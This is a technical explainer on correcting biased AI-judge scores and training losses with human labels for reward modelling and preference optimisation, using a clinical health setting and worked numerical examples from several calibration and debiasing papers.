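The policy learns to write the 600-word answer when trained on either the original or the rescaled scores, but learns to write the 200-word answer when trained on the length-adjusted scores.

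The size of the adjustment matters as well as its direction. The 200-word answer outscores the 600-word one only if the penalty is more than 0.075 per 100 words. At 0.05, the longest answer would still score highest, so the adjustment would not change the policy's first choice. Suppose that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words, and that clinicians' ratings scatter around the corrected score with a standard deviation of 0.3. The team could then estimate the penalty to within about 0.017 per 100 words from 300 ratings. With 30 ratings, the margin would be about 0.054, so an estimate of 0.1 could not rule out a true value of 0.05. Three hundred ratings are therefore enough to estimate one penalty shared by all topics, but not a separate penalty for each of ten topics.

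GRPO also amplifies errors in the penalty. The adjusted scores in the table span only 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the originals, but GRPO divides by the spread, which stretches them back out. A small error in the penalty can then determine which answer training favours.

Rubrics are a useful exception. Even a rising map can change the order of the total scores if a team corrects each criterion separately before adding up the points, because the correction then depends on the criterion. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 0.9 probability of stating the dose correctly and 0.3 of making the referral easy to find, for a total of 1.2. A second answer gets 0.6 and 0.7, for a total of 1.3. If physicians' labels show that the judge is far too lenient about referrals, so that its 0.7 should be 0.3 and its 0.3 should be 0.1, the totals become 1.0 and 0.9, and the first answer ranks higher. Each criterion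 needs its own labels, so this method suits a short rubric that is reused across many prompts.

### Estimating the correction from features of the answer

In the length example, the penalty was simply given. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, provide a way to estimate it. Their method, Bridge, assumes that a hidden score $Z^h$ lies behind people's ratings of an answer, and that the judge's hidden score $Z^l$ is a distorted version of it:

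$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z^h = \frac{Z^l - \gamma^\top X}{\beta}$$

Here $X$ is a list of features, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature shifts the judge relative to people. Fitting takes three steps:

1. The team obtains the judge's probability of giving each rating, either directly from the model's output or by running the judge many times. Maia Polo and colleagues used up to 50 runs per answer.
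2. It converts those probabilities into one number, $Z^l$, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. It fits the human ratings to $Z^l$ and the features with ordinal logistic regression, which also estimates the cutoffs between one rating and the next.

Bridge was tested with six judges on BiGGen Bench and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, it beat the judges' unadjusted scores on accuracy, calibration error and how well the predicted probabilities fitted the human ratings. Putting the labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

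Adding features can improve the predictions further, but Maia Polo and colleagues report that the biggest improvements come before any features are added. This is discouraging for training because, without features, Bridge only stretches and shifts the judge's hidden score, so it cannot change which of two answers ranks higher.

In Bridge's feature estimates, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people's ratings implied, by 0.39–0.83 per standard deviation of length on BiGGen Bench and 0.54–2.05 on Chatbot Arena. In the Rwanda study, three of the five judges rewarded length much more than clinicians did. Both results can be right, because the tasks and most of the judges were different and Bridge holds many other features constant. But subtracting points for length, on the assumption that AI judges favour long answers, would have made the scores of the six judges Bridge tested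 worse. A team therefore needs its own human ratings to determine the direction of the correction.

The correction should match the reward's preference for length to the clinicians' own. Rwandan clinicians also rated longer answers somewhat higher, so removing all effect of length from the reward would overcorrect.

Maia Polo and colleagues call their estimates descriptive associations because they did not test how changing the answers affected the judgements. If the long answers in the human-labelled set also tend to make the referral hard to find, the fitted length penalty will partly reflect that fault. It will then lower the scores of long answers that put the referral first. Features that describe the fault itself would be better, but someone has to measure them on every answer, and no formula can correct for a missing warning if none of the features detects it.

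### Asking the judge more questions

A calibration model can use the judge's own outputs as its features. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations between users and an IT-support chatbot. Eight were about specific qualities, such as conciseness and the suitability of citations, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be. A small neural network then used the judge's probability for every possible answer to each question to predict the rating a particular person would give. Some of the network's weights are shared by all raters and others are specific to one rater, so it can learn that one person is strict or cares more than others about citations.

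They fitted the network to 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations by 24 people, then tested it on 223 real conversations rated from 1 to 4 by the people who had taken part in them:

| Prediction of users' satisfaction | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same average guess for everyone | 0.82 | – |
| Satisfaction score, recalibrated for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
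| All nine questions, without rater-specific weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, with rater-specific weights | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Recalibrating the satisfaction score alone was barely more accurate than always guessing the average. Adding the extra questions reduced the error much more. It can also change how two conversations rank, because conversations with the same satisfaction score may have very different conciseness scores.

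The correlations are less encouraging for using the predictions as a reward. Without the rater-specific weights, the nine questions did no better than the recalibrated satisfaction score. Part of the 0.35 correlation may therefore come from knowing which raters are generous, which doesn't help choose between two answers for the same person. A new answer in training also has no rater, so the team would have to average the predictions over its raters or decide whose standards to use.

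The judge's inaccurate scores limited the correlation more than the formula did. When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each person's own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. Some of that rise probably came from people who liked a conversation and rated it higher on every question. Still, the result suggests that a team with a poor correlation should first find out which questions its judge answers badly. In this study, the judge's scores for redundancy, conciseness and efficiency had almost no correlation with people's.

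Hashemi and colleagues propose using the predicted rating as a reward in reinforcement learning but do not test it. They warn that text written to score well on a metric may no longer resemble the text the metric was fitted to.

### Combining several judges

A team can also treat different judges as different sources of evidence. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, combine many comparisons by AI judges with a few by people. They first remove each judge's position bias by modelling the probability that judge $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ as

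$$\sigma\big(s_{ki} - s_{kj} \pm b_k\big)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for an item and $b_k$ is its preference for whichever item it sees first. The sign is plus when $i$ comes first and minus when $j$ does. They then extract the ranking that the judges broadly share, and use the human comparisons to decide how far to trust it.

Ranking 20 items from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 numbers, but scaling the judges' shared ranking to fit those comparisons requires estimating only one. With $n$ human comparisons, relying on the judges is better as long as their shared ranking adds less than about $9/n$ to the average log loss. Log loss is a penalty for poor predictions, and a coin flip scores 0.69. The judges must therefore be more accurate to remain useful as human data grows, since the allowed extra loss is 0.09 with 100 human comparisons but less than 0.003 with 3,200.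 DIAL's adaptive version uses the data to estimate the best balance between the judges' ranking and the human comparisons.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges and tested DIAL on three sets of human preferences. On the largest, from Chatbot Arena, the human-only method needed at least 800 human comparisons to give a usable ranking every time, while DIAL ranked the items well with fewer. With more human comparisons, a rival method that also combines them with judges' verdicts improved Kendall's tau by 0.017–0.056 over human comparisons alone, and DIAL came within 0.013 of the rival.

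However, these items were 20 chatbots, each with many answers and many comparisons. In GRPO, the items are a few new answers that nobody has compared. The judges could still produce a shared ranking of them, but when DIAL relies fully on the judges, the human comparisons are used only to fit one multiplier. A positive multiplier doesn't change the judges' order, so Cai and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether DIAL would correct a reward.

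### When a more complex correction earns its labels

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that a team with labels to calibrate with should keep its weaker judges instead of using only the few best. In Li's simplest model, a judge that picks the better answer with probability $p$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it contributes nothing only if it is right exactly 50% of the time. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets +0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its votes and makes it equally useful.

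On four benchmarks, Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models with smaller panels of their three, five or ten most accurate members. The small panels often did better before calibration, but after beta calibration the full panel had the lower log loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five. On the original RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss with 75 labels that the best five needed more than 300 labels to match.

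The numbers are hard to accept. Each pair on which the prediction favours the wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. The full panel's average loss on JudgeBench, another of the four benchmarks, was 0.016, which would mean that at most about 2% of its predictions were wrong. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of pairs, and rescaling one combined score should not fix nearly all of those errors. It could if most pairs had the same correct label, such as "the first answer is better", because the calibration would learn that label without needing the judges. The theory therefore supports keeping weak judges better than these results do.

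The theory assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Clinical judges often don't, as the Rwandan judges' shared failure on demographic bias shows.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, asked how complex the method for combining judges' verdicts should be. The most flexible option is a table of the average human label for each pattern of verdicts. Seven judges that each say pass or fail can produce 128 patterns, so 300 labels would average between two and three per pattern, and in practice some patterns would have none. The simpler options give each judge one weight or one estimate of its reliability.

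With seven judges, four datasets and five label budgets, the simpler options had lower error in 16 of 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right label depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061, but only once the labels covered all the patterns. Combinations could matter in health too. For example, a judge's bias against short answers might be harmless for medication questions but harmful for emergencies. A team should look for evidence of such effects before paying for the labels a table needs.

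Besides the labels for fitting the correction, Zhu and colleagues count the easily forgotten ones needed to choose the judges and to decide which fitted correction to use. A team with a few hundred clinical ratings, some of them set aside for the release decision, rarely has enough to fit more than one weight per judge or one slope for each of two or three features.

The table below gathers what each correction estimates and whether it could reverse a wrong preference between two answers to the same prompt.

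| Correction | What the human labels determine | Can it reverse the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt or beta | One to three numbers | No |
| Isotonic regression, quantile matching | A rising curve | No, but it can create ties |
| Any of these, for each criterion | A curve for each criterion | Yes, in the total |
| Bridge with features | A slope for each feature, an overall scale and the cutoffs | Yes |
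| LLM-Rubric | The weights of a small network | Yes |
| DIAL, relying fully on the judges | One multiplier | No, apart from reversing the entire ranking |
| Weighted panel | A weight for each judge | Yes, compared with any one judge |

None of the studies behind these methods trained a policy on the corrected scores. A team choosing a method for that purpose should check how often the corrected scores pick the clinicians' preferred answer among answers to the same prompt. Most of these papers emphasize average error, which can fall when a correction shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount. That shift has no effect on GRPO training, because GRPO compares each answer's score with the others for the same prompt.

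### Where a well-scaled score still helps

A reward that only needs to rank answers gains little from a correct scale, but teams also use scores for other purposes, such as comparing prompts. GRPO's advantages average zero in every group, so eight dangerous answers to one question look the same as eight excellent answers to another. Calibrated scores would show that the policy handles the first question badly, and the team could then ask clinicians to write a criterion for it or include more prompts like it.

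Thresholds also need a correct scale. A rule such as "keep only answers that clinicians would accept at least 80% of the time" works as intended only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of acceptance. The same is true of abstention, where the system gives no verdict. A team might send every answer scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 to a clinician, or leave it out of training. With an overconfident judge, hardly any answers would fall in that range, so doubtful answers would be used in training without review.

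The scale also sets the balance with the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its reference model. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, if one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7. If the judge exaggerates the gap to 0.3, the factor is 20, so an overconfident judge has the same effect as a weaker penalty. This effect disappears in standard GRPO because dividing by the spread discards the reward's original scale. Some variants subtract the mean but skip the division, so calibrating the reward does change their updates.

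### A test inside reinforcement learning

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used one of those variants, Dr. GRPO, to train a small model on mathematics problems. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, reads a solution and gives the probability that its final answer is correct, without seeing the correct answer. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling. They fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 solutions written by four other models, using labels from an answer key, not human judgement.

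The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on problems from a dataset called MATH. The runs differed only in their reward, and the team tested each policy on 500 separate problems:

| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

So a judge without access to the right answers trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The random reward achieved almost nothing, so the gain came from the information in the judge's scores rather than from training itself.

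The experiment does not show that calibration caused the gain, because both judges were calibrated with Platt scaling fitted to the same 1,024 labels. They differed only in how the researchers obtained each judge's probabilities. The policy trained with the ordinary judge finished 1.3 points lower, which could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy on either judge's uncalibrated scores, which would have isolated the benefit of calibration.

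The fitted parameters suggest the benefit would be modest. The slope was 1.04, so Platt scaling mainly lowered the decision model's probabilities, turning 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.5 into 0.36. When only one of eight solutions was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time, against 52% for the ordinary judge. That advantage must have come from the decision model judging the solutions better, because Platt scaling did not change their order.

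The calibration held up fairly well as the policy changed. During training, the decision model's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, about half the ordinary judge's error. It did worse in a second experiment that used only problems the policy usually failed. Its average predicted chance of a correct answer was 28% when the true figure was 17%, and the policy trained with it finished at 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. That difference could again be chance.

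Outside mathematics, the team tested the judge's probabilities but did not train on them. Reusing the Platt parameters fitted on mathematics reduced the decision model's error on general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. On code, the error was still 0.142, and only 74% of the solutions that the judge had originally scored above 0.9 were right. Refitting with 100 labelled code solutions reduced the error to 0.090. A health team could similarly refit on emergencies or on questions in Kinyarwanda instead of trusting a correction fitted to routine questions in English.

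All the training results come from one run per reward, using one small policy and problems with a single right answer. Clinicians' ratings are noisier than an answer key, and no comparable experiment has used them.

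## Correcting the training loss with human labels

A team can leave the individual AI scores unchanged and subtract the AI judge's average error from the training loss. The team measures this error on answers that people have also labelled. Unlike a length penalty, this correction doesn't require a list of suspected biases, because the measured error includes any bias that shows up in the human-labelled answers.

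### Correcting an average

Suppose an AI judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers that people also rated, the judge passes 77% and people pass 65%, so the judge is 12 points too lenient. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 12 points from the result on the large set:

$$78\% - (77\% - 65\%) = 66\%$$

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If, among the 200 answers with human labels, the judge passes 32 that people fail and fails 8 that people pass, the standard error of the 12-point gap is $\sqrt{(0.20 - 0.12^2)/200}$, or 3.0 points. The judge's pass rate on the 10,000 answers has a standard error of only 0.4 points. The combined standard error is about 3.1 points, so the true pass rate probably lies between 60% and 72%. Another million AI verdicts would barely narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes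 from the 200 human labels.

The human ratings alone would have given 65% with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the judge has helped only a little. A partial correction helps more. The general form is

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar G_N - \bar G_n)$$

where $\bar H_n$ is the people's pass rate on the $n$ human-labelled answers, and $\bar G_n$ and $\bar G_N$ are the judge's pass rates on the small and large sets. The bracket compares the judge with itself on two random samples. It averages zero however biased the judge is, so $\lambda$ can take any value without introducing bias. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge and setting it to 1 gives 66%. In this example the best value is about 0.6, which gives 65.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points. The 10,000 AI verdicts are then worth about 80 extra human ratings.

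*Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of false statements by medical models, applied a related correction to a judge of answers about patients' discharge summaries. The correction uses the judge's two error rates separately, with medical students' reviews as the reference. In the example, the judge passes 46% of bad answers and fails 6% of good ones, so $J$, the measure of how well a judge separates good answers from bad, is 0.48. The judge's uncorrected pass rate is 78%, and the corrected rate is (0.78 − 0.46) / 0.48, or about 67%. This corrects a measurement of a finished model and doesn't change the model.

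### From an average to a training loss

A training loss is an average too. Each labelled case adds a penalty that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label, and training changes the model to reduce the average penalty. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, put losses where the pass rates stood:

$$L = L_{\text{hum}} + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{AI}}^{N} - L_{\text{AI}}^{n}\big)$$

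Here $L_{\text{hum}}$ is the loss on the human labels, $L_{\text{AI}}^{n}$ is the loss on the AI labels for the same cases, and $L_{\text{AI}}^{N}$ is the loss on the AI labels for all the other cases. The method, PP-SSL, applies this correction at every training step to the gradient, which determines how the model's weights should change to lower the loss. The bracketed term still averages zero, so each step is, on average, the one that human labels for every case would have produced.

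The best $\lambda$ depends on the judge. Minimising Shoham and colleagues' bound on the gradient's noise gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1 + n/N} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the human-label gradients vary from case to case, and $\sigma_e^2$ is how much the difference between the human-label and AI-label gradients varies. If the judge is nearly always right, $\sigma_e^2$ is small and $\lambda^*$ is close to 1. If the two are equal, it is about a half. Nobody knows these quantities beforehand, so PP-SSL adjusts $\lambda$ as training proceeds.

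Shoham and colleagues were concerned with cases where an AI labeller does badly on a minority of cases and its labels vastly outnumber the trusted ones. Ordinary training then fits the AI labels and loses what the trusted labels show about that minority. In their regression and classification experiments, PP-SSL did better than ordinary pooling when the data contained such a group. They did not train language models.

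### Debiased DPO, step by step

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. Turned around, this says that an answer's reward is $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the policy itself implies a reward gap between them:

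$$m = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the first answer is labeled the winner and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if the second is.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct this loss in four steps:

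1. The AI judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and the team writes down the ordinary DPO loss on those labels.
2. The judge also labels the $n$ pairs that people have labelled. For each of these pairs, the team takes the loss under the judge's label minus the loss under the human label.
3. A weighted average of those differences estimates how far the judge's errors have shifted the loss.
4. The team subtracts that estimate and trains the policy on what remains.

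With $\hat Z$ for the judge's label, $Z$ for the human one and $\ell$ for the loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big]$$

Pairs on which the judge and the person agree drop out of the second sum. In the other pairs, reversing the label changes the loss by exactly $m$. The judge described earlier picks the shorter answer in 45% of pairs, while clinicians would pick it in 60%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the policy has the same gap $m$ in favour of the shorter answer in every pair. The AI-label loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.45$, at a gap of −0.2. Subtracting the estimated bias of $0.15m$ moves the lowest point to $\sigma(m) = 0.60$, a gap of +0.4, so the policy now favours shorter answers, as clinicians do. With 300 human-labelled pairs,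 the 15-point bias has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the corrected gap could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

An ordinary DPO loss cannot fall below zero, but the subtraction lets the correction for a disputed pair keep falling as the policy moves further towards the human's choice. A policy that memorised a few dozen disputed pairs could therefore lower the loss indefinitely without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues exclude this in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, and in their experiments they went through the data only once. A team that repeats a small set of clinicians' labels many times would have less protection.

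### Weights for answers from another model

The weights $w_i$ are there because people may have labelled answers from a different model, such as an older one. The judge's errors on those answers may not be typical of its errors on the new ones. Each human-labelled pair therefore gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

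If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, the pair counts four times. Weighting by this density ratio corrects the sample in the same way as dividing by a case's chance of selection.

When the old model's probabilities are unavailable, Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and convert its confidence into a weight. They train a separate classifier on each half of the human-labelled prompts and use it only on the other half, so that no pair is weighted by a classifier trained on it. They also keep every weight between 0.8 and 1.25, because very large weights would let a few pairs dominate the correction. A pair that should count four times therefore counts only 1.25 times, so much of the mismatch remains. In their summarisation test, the weights raised the win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error.

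Under the stronger set of conditions in their theory, the error due to scarce human labels scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is how often the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. For the same error, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs therefore needs about a quarter as many labels as one that disagrees on 40%. Improving the judge's prompt before paying for labels may be the cheaper way to reduce this error.

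### DIPO drops the single score

Bradley–Terry gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent clinicians who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Also, when everyone prefers the same answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is infinite, and training can push the policy toward that answer with little restraint from the KL penalty.

Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), Xia and colleagues' second method, does not use scores. It directly maximises the chance that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty. At each step, both models write new answers, and the AI judge estimates how often the policy's answer wins. The algorithm uses the human-labelled pairs to estimate the judge's error, then subtracts it. The weights in this correction depend on how likely the current policy is to write the human-labelled answers,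 so they shift as the policy changes.

A variant, DIPO+, adds a second estimate of the win rate that uses only the human labels. Xia and colleagues point out that this extra term roughly doubles the reward part of the objective but not the KL penalty, so the penalty is effectively half as strong at the default setting. Some of DIPO+'s advantage could come from this weaker penalty.

### What Debiased DPO and DIPO achieved

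Xia and colleagues tested both methods on continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions. They built a known bias into each judge. The sentiment judge picked the first answer when the two answers were close, the summary judge was biased towards longer text, and the dialogue judge was biased towards answers it was likely to generate itself. These judges agreed with the target labels on 63–67% of pairs. By default, 20% of pairs had target labels, or about 1,000 pairs for sentiment, 3,000 for summaries and 2,500 for dialogue.

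The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, according to the source of the target labels. "Pooled" training mixed target and AI labels without correction, and "all target labels" is the ideal case with no AI labels.

| Training | Sentiment | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 49.9% | 51.1% |
| DPO, pooled | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
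| DPO, all target labels | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| IPO, pooled | 70.2% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| IPO, all target labels | 89.5% | 78.3% | 63.6% |

Debiased DPO scored about three points higher than pooling on each task. That closed 55% of the gap to the ideal case for sentiment, but only 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. Each dialogue figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points, and none of the margins account for differences between training runs.

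The number of target labels mattered in the expected way for Debiased DPO on summaries:

| Share of pairs with target labels | Pooled DPO | Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

The corrected loss did about as well with 10% of target labels as pooling did with 30%. DIPO's results were less consistent, and its win rate dropped from 69.8% to 68.2% when the share of target labels rose from 20% to 30%.

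All the target labels came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labeled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human raters on summaries and dialogue, then judged the results. When GPT-6 Luna, which had played no part in training, was the judge, Debiased DPO still gained 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, but DIPO lost 0.6 on summaries. With only 5% target labels, Debiased DPO's advantage on summaries was 0.4 points when judged by Luna, compared with 2.4 when judged by Haiku.

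Xia and colleagues also do not report a policy trained on the 20% of target labels alone, which is the comparison a clinical team would most want. Their results show that correcting AI labels works better than pooling them, but not whether it works better than discarding them.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Methods that insist on an unbiased gradient pay for it in noise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, propose leaving part of the judge's bias in. Their gradient is a weighted mix:

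$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{hum}} + (1 - a - b)\,g_{\text{AI}} + b\,G_{\text{AI}}$$

The first gradient comes from human labels on $n$ cases in the current batch, the second from AI labels on the same cases, and the third from AI labels on $N$ other cases. Training uses only human labels when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and only AI labels when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = \lambda$ gives PP-SSL.

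Human labels get weight $a$ and AI labels get weight $1 - a$. If the AI-label gradient is off by $B$ on average, the mixed gradient is off by $(1-a)B$ on average. The second weight, $b$, affects only the noise.

Unbiased methods keep $a$ at 1. Even with unlimited AI labels and the best $b$, the variance then cannot fall below

$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the human-label and AI-label gradients from case to case, and $C$ is their covariance. $S$ is the part of the human signal that the AI labels cannot predict. In the pass-rate example it is 0.16. Dividing by 200 gives 0.0008, whose square root is the 2.8 points found earlier. Frankel and colleagues cite a related proof by Dorner and colleagues. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the human labels needed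 by more than half.

Letting $a$ fall below 1 gives a total squared error, with plenty of AI labels and the best $b$, of

$$(1-a)^2 B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The first term is squared bias and the second is noise. The sum is smallest where $(1-a)B^2 = a\,S/n$, which gives

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad \text{error} = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

Take $S/n = 0.01$, which is what an $S$ of 0.16 gives with 16 human-labelled cases per step:

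| Judge's bias $B$ | Best weight $a^*$ | Error at $a^*$ | Error if unbiased ($a = 1$) | Error with AI labels only ($a = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.0096 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Mixing human labels with the AI judge's ratings gives a fifth of the error of an unbiased method when the judge is slightly biased. If the judge is badly biased, the mix gives almost all the weight to the human labels and gains almost nothing.

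The savings depend on counting bias and noise as equally harmful. In the first row, the correction leaves 80% of the judge's bias in place. Over a training run, noise partly cancels but the remaining bias accumulates, so Frankel and colleagues derive a variant meant to remove that bias over a long run. However, a team that draws its batches from the same few hundred labels cannot expect all the noise to cancel, because the labels repeat.

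Nobody knows $B$ or $S$ in advance, so ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training. For GRPO, it splits the human-labelled prompts in each batch into two halves and compares the human-label and AI-label gradients in each half. If the AI-label gradients differ from the human-label gradients in the same direction in both halves, that is evidence of bias. If the directions are unrelated, the difference is probably noise. For reward models and DPO, it compares halves in a similar way and changes $a$ and $b$ gradually.

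With GRPO, ABC-Align also computes separate advantages from the human and AI rewards before mixing their gradients, because mixing the rewards first would give a different result. Leniency that is equal across a group still cancels, so it adds nothing to $B$.

### How ABC-Align performed

Frankel and colleagues' largest experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama models. For reward models, they took about 80,000 preference pairs, kept the original labels on 1–10% of them and created the "AI" labels by randomly flipping some of the originals. In the hardest case, with about 800 original labels and 20% of the AI labels flipped, ABC-Align's reward model picked the right answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL's and 64% for one trained on the original labels alone.

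Random flips don't closely imitate a judge's preference for long answers, and they make the subtraction less necessary. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, the team tried fixed weights instead of adaptive ones. The best fixed setting, about $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, removes the middle term of the formula and leaves an ordinary weighted average of human and AI labels, with no correction. It reached about 69%, compared with 68% for the adaptive method. This is a reason to try giving human labels extra weight before building anything more complicated.

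A second test is closer to the problem in health, because it used real AI labellers with real biases, such as preferences about length and formatting. With 5% human labels, accuracy on held-out pairs was:

| AI labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
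| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Once agreement fell to 66%, pooling did worse than ignoring the AI labels, but neither correction did. Two of ABC-Align's results are strange, though. It did better with the labeller that agreed with people 74% of the time than with the more accurate one. It also gained five points from a labeller with randomly set weights, whose labels contain no information about what people prefer. Either the results vary by several points from run to run, or mixing in AI labels helps for a reason unrelated to their content, such as reducing overfitting. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the differences between them.

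The other two experiments trained policies. With DPO, 10% of labels flipped and 5% of labels original, the policy's implied reward favoured the right answer in 72% of held-out pairs, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for the original labels alone. With 30% original labels, the figures were 75%, 72%, 70% and 68%. The original labels in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, which is a dataset of AI-generated feedback, as Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey. The measure also does not show whether people would prefer the policy's answers.

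With GRPO on school mathematics problems, ABC-Align solved 72.1% when 5% of prompts had trusted rewards and 75.2% when 30% did, about 1.5–2 points more than PP-SSL. The trusted reward was an automatic check of the final answer, which could score eight new answers per prompt at every step for almost nothing. At the Rwanda study's price, one clinician's ratings of eight answers would cost about $73, and the next step would need new ratings. A clinical team using GRPO would have to replace the clinicians with a reward model trained on human ratings, and that model's errors would carry over into the correction.

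### When the labels or the sample are wrong

These methods treat the human label as the truth, so any mistake the raters share is counted as the judge's bias, and training moves the policy towards that mistake. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical models, had three physicians mark answers as safe or unsafe. One physician marked 5.8% of answers unsafe in one set and later 87.8% in another, giving nearly identical reasons on 79 of 90 items. The researchers excluded those labels. If the other two physicians had each marked 6% of the answers unsafe, including the third would have raised the average to about 33%, and a corrected loss would have treated a reasonable judge as failing to detect unsafe answers.

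When clinicians honestly disagree, the human gradients in ABC-Align vary more, which raises $S$ and lowers $a^*$. In the table above, doubling $S/n$ to 0.02 would cut the weight on human labels from 0.50 to 0.33 for a judge with a bias of 0.1. ABC-Align would therefore rely most on the AI judge where clinicians disagree most. That is sensible if they disagree because of mistakes, but not if they hold different views of good care.

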